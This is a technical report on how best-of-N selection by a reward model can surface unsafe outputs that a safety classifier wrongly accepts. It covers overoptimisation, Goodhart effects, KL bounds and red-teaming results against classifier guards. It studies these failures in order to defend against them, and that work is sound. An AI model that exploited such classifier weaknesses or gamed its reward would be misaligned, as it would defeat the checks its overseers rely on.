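# Safety classifiers under best-of-N selection by a reward model

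## The safety classifier, the reward model and the search

A safety classifier is a model that scores another model's outputs so that a system can block those that look harmful. Best-of-N selection can improve answers without retraining the language model. The system draws N outputs for the same prompt and returns the one scored highest by a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. Engineers can combine the two by having the classifier discard outputs and the reward model choose among the rest. But every classifier wrongly accepts a few unsafe outputs, and a search for high reward may return those more often than random selection would. Whether this happens depends on how the two models work and where the classifier sits in the pipeline.

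### The safety classifier

People first read outputs and label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. Developers then train the safety classifier to predict the labels of new outputs. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes how Google did this for a dialogue model of the same name. Crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with the model, some natural, some on sensitive topics and some meant to provoke it into violating its safety objectives. Other crowdworkers checked each response against those objectives. A response received the label 1 if, for every objective, at least two of three raters saw no violation, and 0 otherwise.

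In a narrower case, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a system that continues a story by one sentence without injuring any character. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they describe how contractors marked continuations as injurious, non-injurious or "Unsure". The researchers trained their classifier to treat every "Unsure" continuation as injurious. A classifier's strictness therefore depends partly on how its training data is labelled, as well as on its threshold.

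If higher classifier scores mean safer outputs, the system accepts outputs that score at or above the threshold and blocks the rest. A false acceptance is an unsafe output that the system accepts, and a false rejection is a safe output that it blocks. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better classifier.

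Developers can change a threshold at any time without retraining, as *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) points out for a detector that scores users' requests instead of outputs. That detector gives more dangerous requests higher scores, so raising its threshold lets more of them through. Some classifiers also have built-in settings for strictness. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

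How much a strict threshold lowers quality depends on what happens after a rejection. Ziegler and colleagues blocked any continuation with an injury score above roughly 0.2%, a very cautious threshold. At that setting, their baseline classifier accepted 2 of the 2,447 injurious continuations in the test set and blocked 25.5% of the harmless ones. Yet human raters comparing filtered with unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. False rejections did little damage because the system drew another continuation.

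General-purpose classifiers, which some papers call guard models or guardrails, make many more errors on harder material. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them. On final responses, the most balanced classifier, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, accepted 10.60% of the unsafe ones and blocked 14.76% of the safe ones. These figures can't be compared directly with Redwood's, because *TRACE* spans nine categories of risk and ten styles of attack, and two of the four models that wrote its responses had been deliberately edited to remove their tendency to refuse. Its labels also come mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements between models.

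A false rejection also differs from a refusal. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that an external guard may block a safe and helpful answer that the language model would have given. When the language model itself refuses, the refusal is an output like any other, and a safety classifier should usually accept it.

Papers on this subject use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues use "positive" to mean that the classifier flagged an output as harmful, so an unsafe output that it accepts is a "false negative". In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) use "positive" to mean accepted, so the same error is a "false positive". Readers who carry either term from one convention to the other could mistake a safety failure for excess caution, so the rest of this report calls the error a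 "false acceptance".

### The reward model

A reward model also scores outputs, but it learns from comparisons, in which annotators see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

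To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Developers commonly build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number.

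The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change the predicted preferences. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The model predicts that annotators will prefer an answer with a reward of 3 to one with a reward of 2, but this doesn't show that the preferred answer is good or safe. Relative rewards are enough for best-of-N, which only ranks answers to one prompt.

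The scores are a proxy for what people want, and in places a loose one. Liu and colleagues describe the underlying feedback as noisy, subjective and variable between annotators. A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. In their survey's running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The user prefers the longer answer. The label doesn't record whether the user chose it for the name, the length or the polite warning, so a reward model fitted to many such pairs could end up rewarding the warning. The reward model also has to extrapolate to outputs unlike any the annotators compared. Scoring errors matter more under selection than on average, because the highest of many scores is unusually likely to be an overestimate.

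### Best-of-N and filter-then-rank

Plain best-of-N uses no classifier. The system draws N independent outputs from the sampler (the language model together with its settings) and returns the one with the highest reward. The optimisation pressure is the distance between the returned outputs and what the sampler ordinarily writes, and it increases with N.

Filter-then-rank adds the classifier. Wachi and colleagues call it constrained best-of-N, and it runs as follows:

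1. Draw N outputs from the sampler for one fixed prompt.
2. Score each output with the safety classifier and keep those that reach the threshold.
3. If no output remains, abstain: return nothing, or a stock refusal.
4. Otherwise, return the remaining output with the highest reward.

The system abstains less often as N grows. If the classifier accepts a share q of the sampler's outputs for a prompt, the chance that it accepts none of N is (1 − q)^N. If it accepts one output in ten, the system abstains 35% of the time at N = 10 and about 0.5% of the time at N = 50. A larger N therefore gives the reward model more outputs to choose from and makes the system more likely to answer prompts on which the classifier blocks nearly every output.

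Researchers differ in how they count abstentions. Wachi and colleagues do not treat an abstention as a safety failure, and they compute their experimental failure rates only over cases where the system returned an output. Ziegler and colleagues, who were measuring quality, counted an abstention as a loss when none of 100 attempts produced an acceptable continuation. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose, but a failure rate means little without the abstention rate, because a filter that blocks everything never returns an unsafe output.

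The procedure draws outputs independently and evaluates each one after it is finished. Other methods intervene earlier. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to every token as the model writes it, using an estimate of how likely the finished text is to be safe. This threshold involves the same kind of trade-off, since more safety comes with more interference in outputs that would have been safe anyway.

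### Five candidates

This example uses invented numbers to show how the selection rules differ. The sampler has produced five outputs for one prompt, and the system accepts outputs with a safety score of at least 0.80.

| Candidate | Safety score | Classifier's decision | Reward | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | accept | 0.4 | safe |
| B | 0.91 | accept | 1.1 | safe |
| C | 0.84 | accept | 1.9 | unsafe |
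| D | 0.35 | block | 2.6 | unsafe |
| E | 0.72 | block | 1.5 | safe |

Plain best-of-N returns D, which has the highest reward but is unsafe. Filter-then-rank blocks D and E and returns C, which has the highest reward of the remaining three. C is also unsafe, so it is a false acceptance. Returning it is what Wachi and colleagues call safety hacking, where the system returns an unsafe output that passed the filter. A system that ignored reward and picked an accepted output at random would return A, B or C with equal probability. Sometimes the user would get A, which is safe but dull. This system would return something unsafe a third of the time, whereas filter-then-rank returns C every time.

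The filter helped by removing D, but it also wrongly rejected E, which filter-then-rank would have returned if the classifier had made no mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 readmits E, but the system still returns C because C has a higher reward. At 0.90, the classifier blocks C and the system returns B. At 0.98, the classifier accepts nothing and the system abstains.

C's reward is only 0.8 higher than B's. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this lead predicts that annotators would prefer C in 69% of comparisons, but best-of-N selection always picks the candidate with the higher reward. If the reward model had given C a reward of 1.0, the user would have received the safe answer B, even though the classifier made the same error.

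### Pipelines that filter and rank

LaMDA worked in this way in 2022. It generated several candidate responses, predicted a safety rating for each, and dropped those that fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by a weighted sum, 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), and returned the top one. A single network generated the responses and produced both the safety and ranking scores. The ranking score served the same purpose as a reward model, but was not quite one in the sense used here, because crowdworkers had rated responses one at a time rather than in pairs. Thoppilan and colleagues report significant gains in safety and quality from the technique. They had also retrained the generator on dialogue filtered by the same scorers, so the gains cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

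Wachi and colleagues call the sequence of sampling, rejecting and ranking typical of current practice. They support this with research papers, some of which introduce publicly available safety classifiers, but cite no account of a named commercial product, so it is hard to say how widely companies run exactly this pipeline. Its use in current research is easier to establish. In their own experiment, for example, they drew 256 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, filtered them with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 at a threshold of 0.95, and ranked the remaining responses with a reward model named Beaver.

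### Three roles for a classifier

In all these pipelines, the classifier filters candidates during selection. Only its pass/fail verdict affects the choice, so candidate A's score of 0.97 gave it no advantage over C's 0.84.

A classifier can also serve as a judge that plays no part in the selection. The reward model picks a winner, and the classifier then scores it. In the example, a classifier used this way with plain best-of-N would have given D a score of 0.35 and correctly flagged it. Researchers use such a judge to count unsafe outputs or to test whether the classifier still detects them after selection has changed what they look like.

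Finally, the search can maximise the classifier's score directly, with no separate reward model. It then favours whatever the classifier overrates. *Redwood Research's current project*, a post written while the work was under way, describes a plan to use the classifier first to reject continuations and then as the reward model for training a new generator by reinforcement learning. In the second step, the generator could learn to produce the kinds of text that the classifier had wrongly accepted in the first.

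The rest of this report is mainly about the filter and the outside judge, and covers maximising the classifier's own score only for comparison. The same model should not be both filter and judge in one test. Every output that passes Llama Guard has already cleared its threshold, so Llama Guard cannot count its own false acceptances. Wachi and colleagues used a different model as the judge, the classifier that accompanies HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They treat its verdicts as a reference rather than as the truth. This judge also makes errors, which carry over into the measured rate of safety hacking.

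## How hard best-of-N selection pushes compared with other searches

Best-of-256 searches harder than best-of-4, but N doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which retrains the sampler, or to red-teaming, in which people look for prompts that get past the safeguards. Researchers who compare searches over outputs therefore usually measure optimisation pressure as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the returned outputs' distribution from the sampler's.

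### Optimisation pressure as KL divergence

For a fixed prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the sampler writes output y in a single draw, and π(y) the probability that the search returns it. Then:

KL = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the outputs that the search returns

KL is measured in nats, using the natural logarithm. A search that returned ordinary draws from the sampler would have a KL of 0. A search that discarded nine tenths of the sampler's outputs and returned one of the rest at random would have a KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats, because each remaining output would be ten times as likely as before.

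For best-of-N, the KL depends on N alone as long as no two outputs tie:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

An output's rank u is the share of the sampler's outputs that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by that factor. The KL from the sampler is the average of the factor's logarithm, log N + (N − 1)·log u, over the returned outputs. Since log u averages −1/N over those outputs, the KL is log N − (N − 1)/N. It doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, and scoring the outputs with arbitrary numbers would produce the same KL.

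The formula log N − (N − 1)/N is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original sampler, though many papers treat it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this for language models, which can write the same output twice. If δ is the probability of the sampler's most likely output, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long, varied answers, where δ is tiny. In the paper's counterexample, the sampler has two equally likely outputs, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and keeps rising.

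Suppose that in a safety test, the sampler answers a dangerous prompt with the same stock refusal a third of the time, and the reward model ranks that refusal highest. The KL divergence from the sampler then can't exceed log 3, or 1.10 nats, at any N. A researcher who reported 5.91 nats for a best-of-1,000 test on this prompt would greatly overstate the selection pressure.

### The cap on rare outputs

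KL is an average over everything the search returns, but a safety test is about one rare kind of output, whose probability is simpler to bound directly. Suppose the sampler produces that kind of output with probability p. Best-of-N can return one only if at least one of the N draws is of that kind. The chance that none is equals (1 − p)^N, so best-of-N returns that kind of output with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np.

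This cap needs no assumption about the scores, so it holds for even the worst possible reward model. Beirami and colleagues apply the same expression to single outputs in one of their bounds on the KL divergence. Wachi and colleagues construct a case that reaches the cap exactly. It has two possible outputs; the rarer one is unsafe but accepted, and the reward model ranks it first. So nobody can prove a lower cap for best-of-N without knowing more about the reward model, but a rule that deliberately limits the selection pressure, such as pessimistic selection, can have one.

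| N | KL in nats | Cap if p is 1 in 100 | Cap if p is 1 in 10,000 | Cap if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% | 0.16% | 0.0016% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92.4% | 2.5% | 0.026% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.10% |

Exposure to rare outputs keeps growing long after increasing N stops adding much benefit. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the reward model ranks the returned output above a fresh draw from the sampler at most N/(N + 1) of the time. That limit is 94% at N = 16 and 99.6% at N = 256. Over the same range, the cap on the probability of returning a 1-in-10,000 output rises almost sixteenfold.

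A safety filter reduces the number of outputs that the reward model ranks. If the filter accepts a share q, an average of qN outputs remain, or about 26 at N = 256 and q = 0.1. Restricting the choice to the accepted tenth accounts for 2.30 of the 4.55 nats of KL divergence, and ranking by reward accounts for the other 2.25.

The cap still applies to all N draws, but p is now the share of the sampler's outputs that are both unsafe and accepted. Suppose contamination is 1%, meaning that 1% of accepted outputs are unsafe. With q = 0.1, p is 0.001, and at N = 256 the system returns an unsafe output at most 22.6% of the time. A random choice among the accepted outputs would do so 1% of the time. The true rate depends on the upper tails of the rewards, which the next section covers.

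### Direct and indirect pressure

The KL formula and the cap hold whatever score the search maximises, but the score determines which of the classifier's errors the search exposes.

Under direct pressure, the search maximises the classifier's safety score, so it returns an unsafe output only if the classifier scores that output above every safe candidate. In the five-candidate example, it would return A, which has the highest safety score, and the false acceptance of C would do no harm. Under indirect pressure, the search maximises a reward instead, as filter-then-rank did when it returned C.

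Indirect pressure on the classifier doesn't necessarily make unsafe outputs more common. If the safe and unsafe outputs it accepts have the same reward distribution, the selected output is unsafe as often as accepted outputs are overall, whatever N is. Selection raises that rate only if reward correlates with the classifier's errors. This may happen if, for example, the reward model scores full answers to harmful requests above vague ones and the classifier misses some of the full answers.

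A classifier can therefore withstand one kind of pressure and fail under the other. If it makes many errors just above the threshold and none near the top of the scale, it would be safe from direct pressure at large N but exposed to a reward model that scores those errors highly. If it instead gives near-perfect scores to some strange kind of unsafe text, direct pressure would select that text, while a reward model that scores it poorly would keep it out of the results.

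### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal:

- **Regressional:** choosing high values of an imperfect proxy also chooses its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
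- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low in winds beyond their design limits.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that leaves the goal untouched, as when a teacher alters grades and no pupil learns more.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

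Best-of-N chooses among finished outputs without altering them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects, causal effects require an intervention and adversarial effects require a second agent, so plain selection can produce only regressional and extremal effects. Under direct pressure, both affect the safety score and grow with N.

With a filter and a reward model, the regressional and extremal effects arise at different steps. Manheim and Garrabrant treat selection as keeping every state whose metric reaches a threshold, which is what a safety filter does. The filter has a regressional effect before any ranking, because it accepts some outputs whose scores are too high. This contamination doesn't grow with N. Ranking by reward can then add an extremal effect by favouring unusual kinds of output that the classifier's training data hardly covered.

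Extremal effects are more worrying than regressional ones when extrapolating from a small test, because they change a system's behaviour sharply as it scales up and so are harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional effects as the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for them. With extremal effects, a classifier could pass tests at N = 16 and N = 64 and still fail at N = 1,000.

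Causal effects become possible when the search changes how outputs are produced. For instance, reinforcement learning might teach a model to add a cautious disclaimer that raises the safety score without changing the harmful content. Red-teamers introduce adversarial effects, and the sampler itself could too if it were able to write outputs designed to pass the filter.

### Measurements with a gold reward model

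The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how far one can optimise against a learned reward before true quality falls. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised outputs against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

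The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL, and the sampler's average gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α determines the early gain, and β how soon further optimisation starts to lower the gold score. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold score is 0.99 at N = 16, peaks at 1.25 near N = 1,400 and falls to 1.16 by N = 60,000. The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of log N.

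Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then tested it on data up to N = 60,000. They describe this as an advance prediction, which makes the curve more credible than one fitted afterward. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the sampler from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL at which the gold score peaked.

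The fall in the gold score is evidence for more than one kind of Goodhart effect. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected gain in gold reward is then a fixed fraction of the gain in the proxy:

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. With this kind of noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. It did fall, so either the noise was of a different kind or another effect was at work. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that heavy-tailed noise can cause a fall by itself when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, because optimisation moves outputs away from those the proxy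 was trained on.

Gao et al. apply the "causal" label more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant do. In their example, long answers tend to be better because they are more informative, so the proxy learns to reward length, and selection then returns long answers that are no better. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, such an error counts as regressional or extremal when it arises from selection alone. On adversarial effects, Gao et al. judged their GPT-3-series models too weak to manipulate a reward model and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Their judgement therefore doesn't establish whether models built since can do so.

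These experiments did not include a safety classifier, and the gold score measured general quality. They most closely match what this report calls direct pressure, where the search maximises the learned score under test. A falling gold score does not show how many outputs are unsafe, and neither curve predicts a false-acceptance rate. The gold model was also an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to transfer, and that the design omits any gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

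### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the curve had half the error of a fit quadratic in KL. But a fit quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-N, did about as well as the curve. The difference between Gao and colleagues' two formulas may therefore matter less than the rise and fall in quality that both describe.

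The 2022 experiments left the effect of the amount of preference data unclear. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL exceeds that logarithm, more optimisation pressure adds no true reward and risks overoptimisation. Since the KL of best-of-N is roughly log N, the largest useful N grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

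They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 outputs for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. For the smallest proxy, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either. For the larger proxies, the square-root rule fit better when the labels were free of noise. As in 2022, a model supplied the preferences. They left tests with human preferences to future work.

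Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling for best-of-N and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. For the latter, they reweighted the same 8,192 outputs by the exponential of each output's proxy reward instead of training a new sampler, so neither method could return outputs the original sampler hadn't produced. The result suggests that the two methods use a given pool of outputs similarly, but it can't show whether they would expose the same errors in a classifier.

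### Reinforcement learning moves the sampler

In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The updated model then writes the next outputs. Liu and colleagues explain that a model trained on reward alone may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore usually maximise the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the original model, where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

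Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the original sampler, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. Suppose each round of training doubled the odds of an unsafe output that began at one in a million. After 20 rounds, the model would write it about half the time. To match that, best-of-N would need an N of about 700,000 and a reward model that always ranked that output first. Real training is less regular, and it has to start from outputs the model already writes. But as one successful output becomes more likely, similar ones tend to as well, including some the model has never sampled.

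A KL penalty doesn't limit the risk from rare errors as tightly as best-of-N does, even when both searches have the same KL divergence from the original model. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of about 4.55 nats. If the original model produces a certain kind of output once in 10,000 samples, best-of-256 returns it at most 2.5% of the time. Another search with the same divergence could return it about 57% of the time, by using nearly all of that divergence to make this one kind of output more likely.

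Gao and colleagues also concluded from their 2022 experiments that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-N's KL grows roughly with log N. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting reward, and a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour.

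Step-by-step searches, such as beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, lie between the two. They extend promising beginnings and drop the others, so the finished outputs are not independent draws. Wachi and colleagues exclude both methods from their theory. The cap of Np doesn't apply either if N counts only the finished outputs, because the search has also examined many partial outputs.

### Red-teaming changes the prompt

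Red-teamers can change p in the cap by rewriting the prompt, seeing what happens and trying again. If one prompt draws an accepted unsafe output once in a million tries and another once in ten, finding the second prompt achieves more than any practical increase in N on the first. Some papers study "best-of-N jailbreaking", which, despite the similar name, consists of repeated randomised attempts. Wachi and colleagues distinguish it from their own setting, where the prompt stays fixed.

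Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ are a recent large example of human red-teaming. The system uses safety classifiers to guard Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) asked testers to find a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight target questions. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the questions, and counted an answer as a success if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

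The final system went through more than 1,700 hours of testing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at publication no tester had found an attack that worked on all eight questions. The researchers had tested three other designs in the same general way:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
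|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which judges prompts and outputs separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that judges each output together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first screen | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system, which also reads the guarded model's internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues rate the final system as the most robust of those they evaluated, but the tests found too few vulnerabilities to establish that it is more robust than the two-stage version. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and about half of all such tests would find one or none. The comparison is even weaker because attempts by the same person are not independent. The evidence that the final system improves on the earliest design is stronger, though one vulnerability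 is too few to estimate a rate precisely.

Whether the two-stage version passes a test also depends on who is searching. Testers in the bounty programme found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal attacks on the same system, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The different result came from a stronger search, so search time is a useful measure. Redwood Research also timed how long people took to find failures in its classifier.

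Even a very long red-teaming exercise covers different things from a best-of-N test. The testers concentrated on a few dangerous questions and on strategies that would work across them. They did not measure how often the classifiers accept unsafe outputs on ordinary prompts, or whether a reward model would favour those outputs. A system could therefore do well in this exercise and still return wrongly accepted outputs more often when it ranks many outputs by reward.

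### What a pass implies for stronger searches

Failing a best-of-N test is stronger evidence about how a classifier will perform under stronger searches than passing one. Best-of-N can make an unsafe output at most N times as likely, so if filter-then-rank returns one 10% of the time at N = 256, at least about 0.04% of the sampler's outputs for those prompts are both unsafe and accepted. A persistent user could get such outputs by resampling, without a clever prompt. Reinforcement learning against the same reward would probably make them more common, since the reward model already ranks them above safe alternatives.

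A classifier can pass a best-of-N test because the unsafe outputs it accepts are too rare to appear among N draws, or because they appear but lose on reward. If they make up one in a million of the sampler's outputs, best-of-1,000 would return an unsafe output at most 0.1% of the time, even if the reward model ranked them all first. Reinforcement learning could still make these outputs common, and a red-teamer could find a prompt for which they are already common.

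If the unsafe outputs do appear but keep getting lower rewards than other outputs, the pass is more informative, because it gives some reason to expect that moderate reinforcement learning against the same reward model won't favour them either. This reason weakens as training moves the model towards outputs that are new to both the classifier and the reward model, and it no longer applies if developers change the reward model. The pass also gives developers little evidence about people who write their own prompts.

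Gao and colleagues extended a curve from N = 1,000 to N = 60,000, showing that results at small N can sometimes predict results at much larger N. But they needed a different curve for reinforcement learning, and neither curve described a safety classifier. Developers have to test a classifier on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning to learn how it holds up against that method, and let people choose the prompts to learn how it holds up against them. Passing a best-of-N test is most useful for a product that also returns the best of N outputs, uses the same sampler, threshold and reward model with a similar N, and receives prompts like those in the test.

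## How selection on reward multiplies a classifier's rare errors

Best-of-N returns a given kind of output with probability at most Np, where p is that kind's share of the sampler's outputs. How close filter-then-rank comes to this cap depends on how the reward model scores the unsafe outputs that the filter accepts. Wachi and colleagues' theory of this dependence uses two quantities. Contamination comes from the filter and is the unsafe share of accepted outputs before ranking. Amplification is the rise above contamination caused by the reward model's ranking.

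### Bounds from the two upper tails

For a fixed prompt and a fixed safety threshold, the accepted outputs fall into a safe group, A, and an unsafe group, B. Group B contains the false acceptances. For any reward level t, two probabilities describe a single draw from the sampler:

a(t) = the probability that the output is in A and its reward exceeds t

b(t) = the probability that the output is in B and its reward exceeds t

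Wachi and colleagues use the term "joint upper tail" for a quantity that combines how common a group is with how often its members earn a high reward. A rare group can therefore have a larger tail than a common one at high rewards.

They prove that, with N independent draws, the probability of returning an unsafe output lies between these bounds for any choice of t and s:

lower bound = (1 − a(t))^N − (1 − a(t) − b(t))^N

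upper bound = 1 − (1 − b(s))^N + (1 − a(s) − b(s))^N

The lower bound is the probability that no safe accepted output scores above t while at least one unsafe accepted output does. In that event, the system must return an unsafe output. The upper bound is one minus the probability that at least one safe output scores above s and no unsafe one does, since the system returns a safe output in that event.

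Suppose that 1% of the sampler's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe output that passes. The system then returns an unsafe output whenever at least one of its N independent samples falls in that 1%, so the probability of an unsafe output is at least 1 − 0.99^N. This lower bound is about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500.

When the groups overlap, the expected numbers Na(t) and Nb(t) give quick bounds on the probability that the selected output is unsafe. If we expect at most 0.1 safe outputs and at least 3 unsafe ones to score above some level t, that probability is at least (1 − 0.1)(1 − e^−3), or about 86%. If we instead expect at least 3 safe outputs and at most 0.1 unsafe ones above t, it is at most about 15%.

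### Small average errors and large N

The limit result follows from the lower bound. Suppose a reward level t can be chosen to rise with N so that there are ever fewer safe outputs above t, with Na(t) tending to 0, and ever more unsafe ones, with Nb(t) tending to infinity. Then the probability of returning an unsafe output tends to 1. "A heavier unsafe tail" is shorthand for the existence of such a t.

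The average accuracy of the two models can't rule this out. Wachi and colleagues prove this with the earlier two-output example, in which the unsafe output is accepted and ranks first, though the sampler writes it with only a small probability ε. Both models score the safe output correctly. The classifier scores the unsafe output exactly at the threshold c, when its true safety is 0, and the reward model overrates it by ξ. The root-mean-square errors are c√ε for the classifier and ξ√ε for the reward model, so both approach zero as ε shrinks.

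Filter-then-rank returns the unsafe output with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is at least 1 − δ when N is log(1/δ)/ε. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the threshold is 0.95, the classifier's root-mean-square error is below 0.01, but at N = 30,000 the system returns the unsafe output 95% of the time. The size of ξ doesn't matter, because ranking depends only on which reward is higher.

This proves that no limit on average error guarantees safety at every N, but accuracy still helps. With the same ε, the unsafe probability at N = 256 is only 2.5%, and cutting ε tenfold would lower it to about 0.26%. To keep that probability from falling, N has to grow as fast as ε shrinks.

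### A toy problem

Wachi and colleagues also simulated a case in which the rewards of safe and unsafe responses overlap. A draw from their sampler is safe and accepted with probability 0.39, unsafe and accepted with probability 0.01, and correctly blocked with probability 0.60. The unsafe share of accepted responses is therefore 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%.

A safe accepted output has a true reward of 0.8, and an unsafe one has a true reward of 0.2. The learned reward adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones. The reward model therefore usually scores a safe output higher than an unsafe one, but its scores for unsafe outputs vary far more.

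Among trials in which the system returned an output, the unsafe rate rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200, which is the true reward of an unsafe output. Choosing at random among the accepted outputs kept the unsafe rate near 2.5% at every N. The rates below for intermediate N are calculated from the same assumptions.

| N | Expected safe accepted outputs | Expected unsafe accepted outputs | Unsafe rate |
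|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 2.3% (simulated) |
| 100 | 39 | 1 | about 14% |
| 256 | 100 | 2.6 | about 29% |
| 1,000 | 390 | 10 | about 69% |
| 8,192 | 3,195 | 82 | 99.96% (simulated) |

At N = 8,192, the highest of the 3,195 safe rewards is typically about 1.5, while the highest of the 82 unsafe rewards is about 2.6. The highest of many normal draws rises very slowly with the number of draws, so the fivefold difference in spread affects the highest reward much more than the 39-to-1 ratio of safe to unsafe outputs does.

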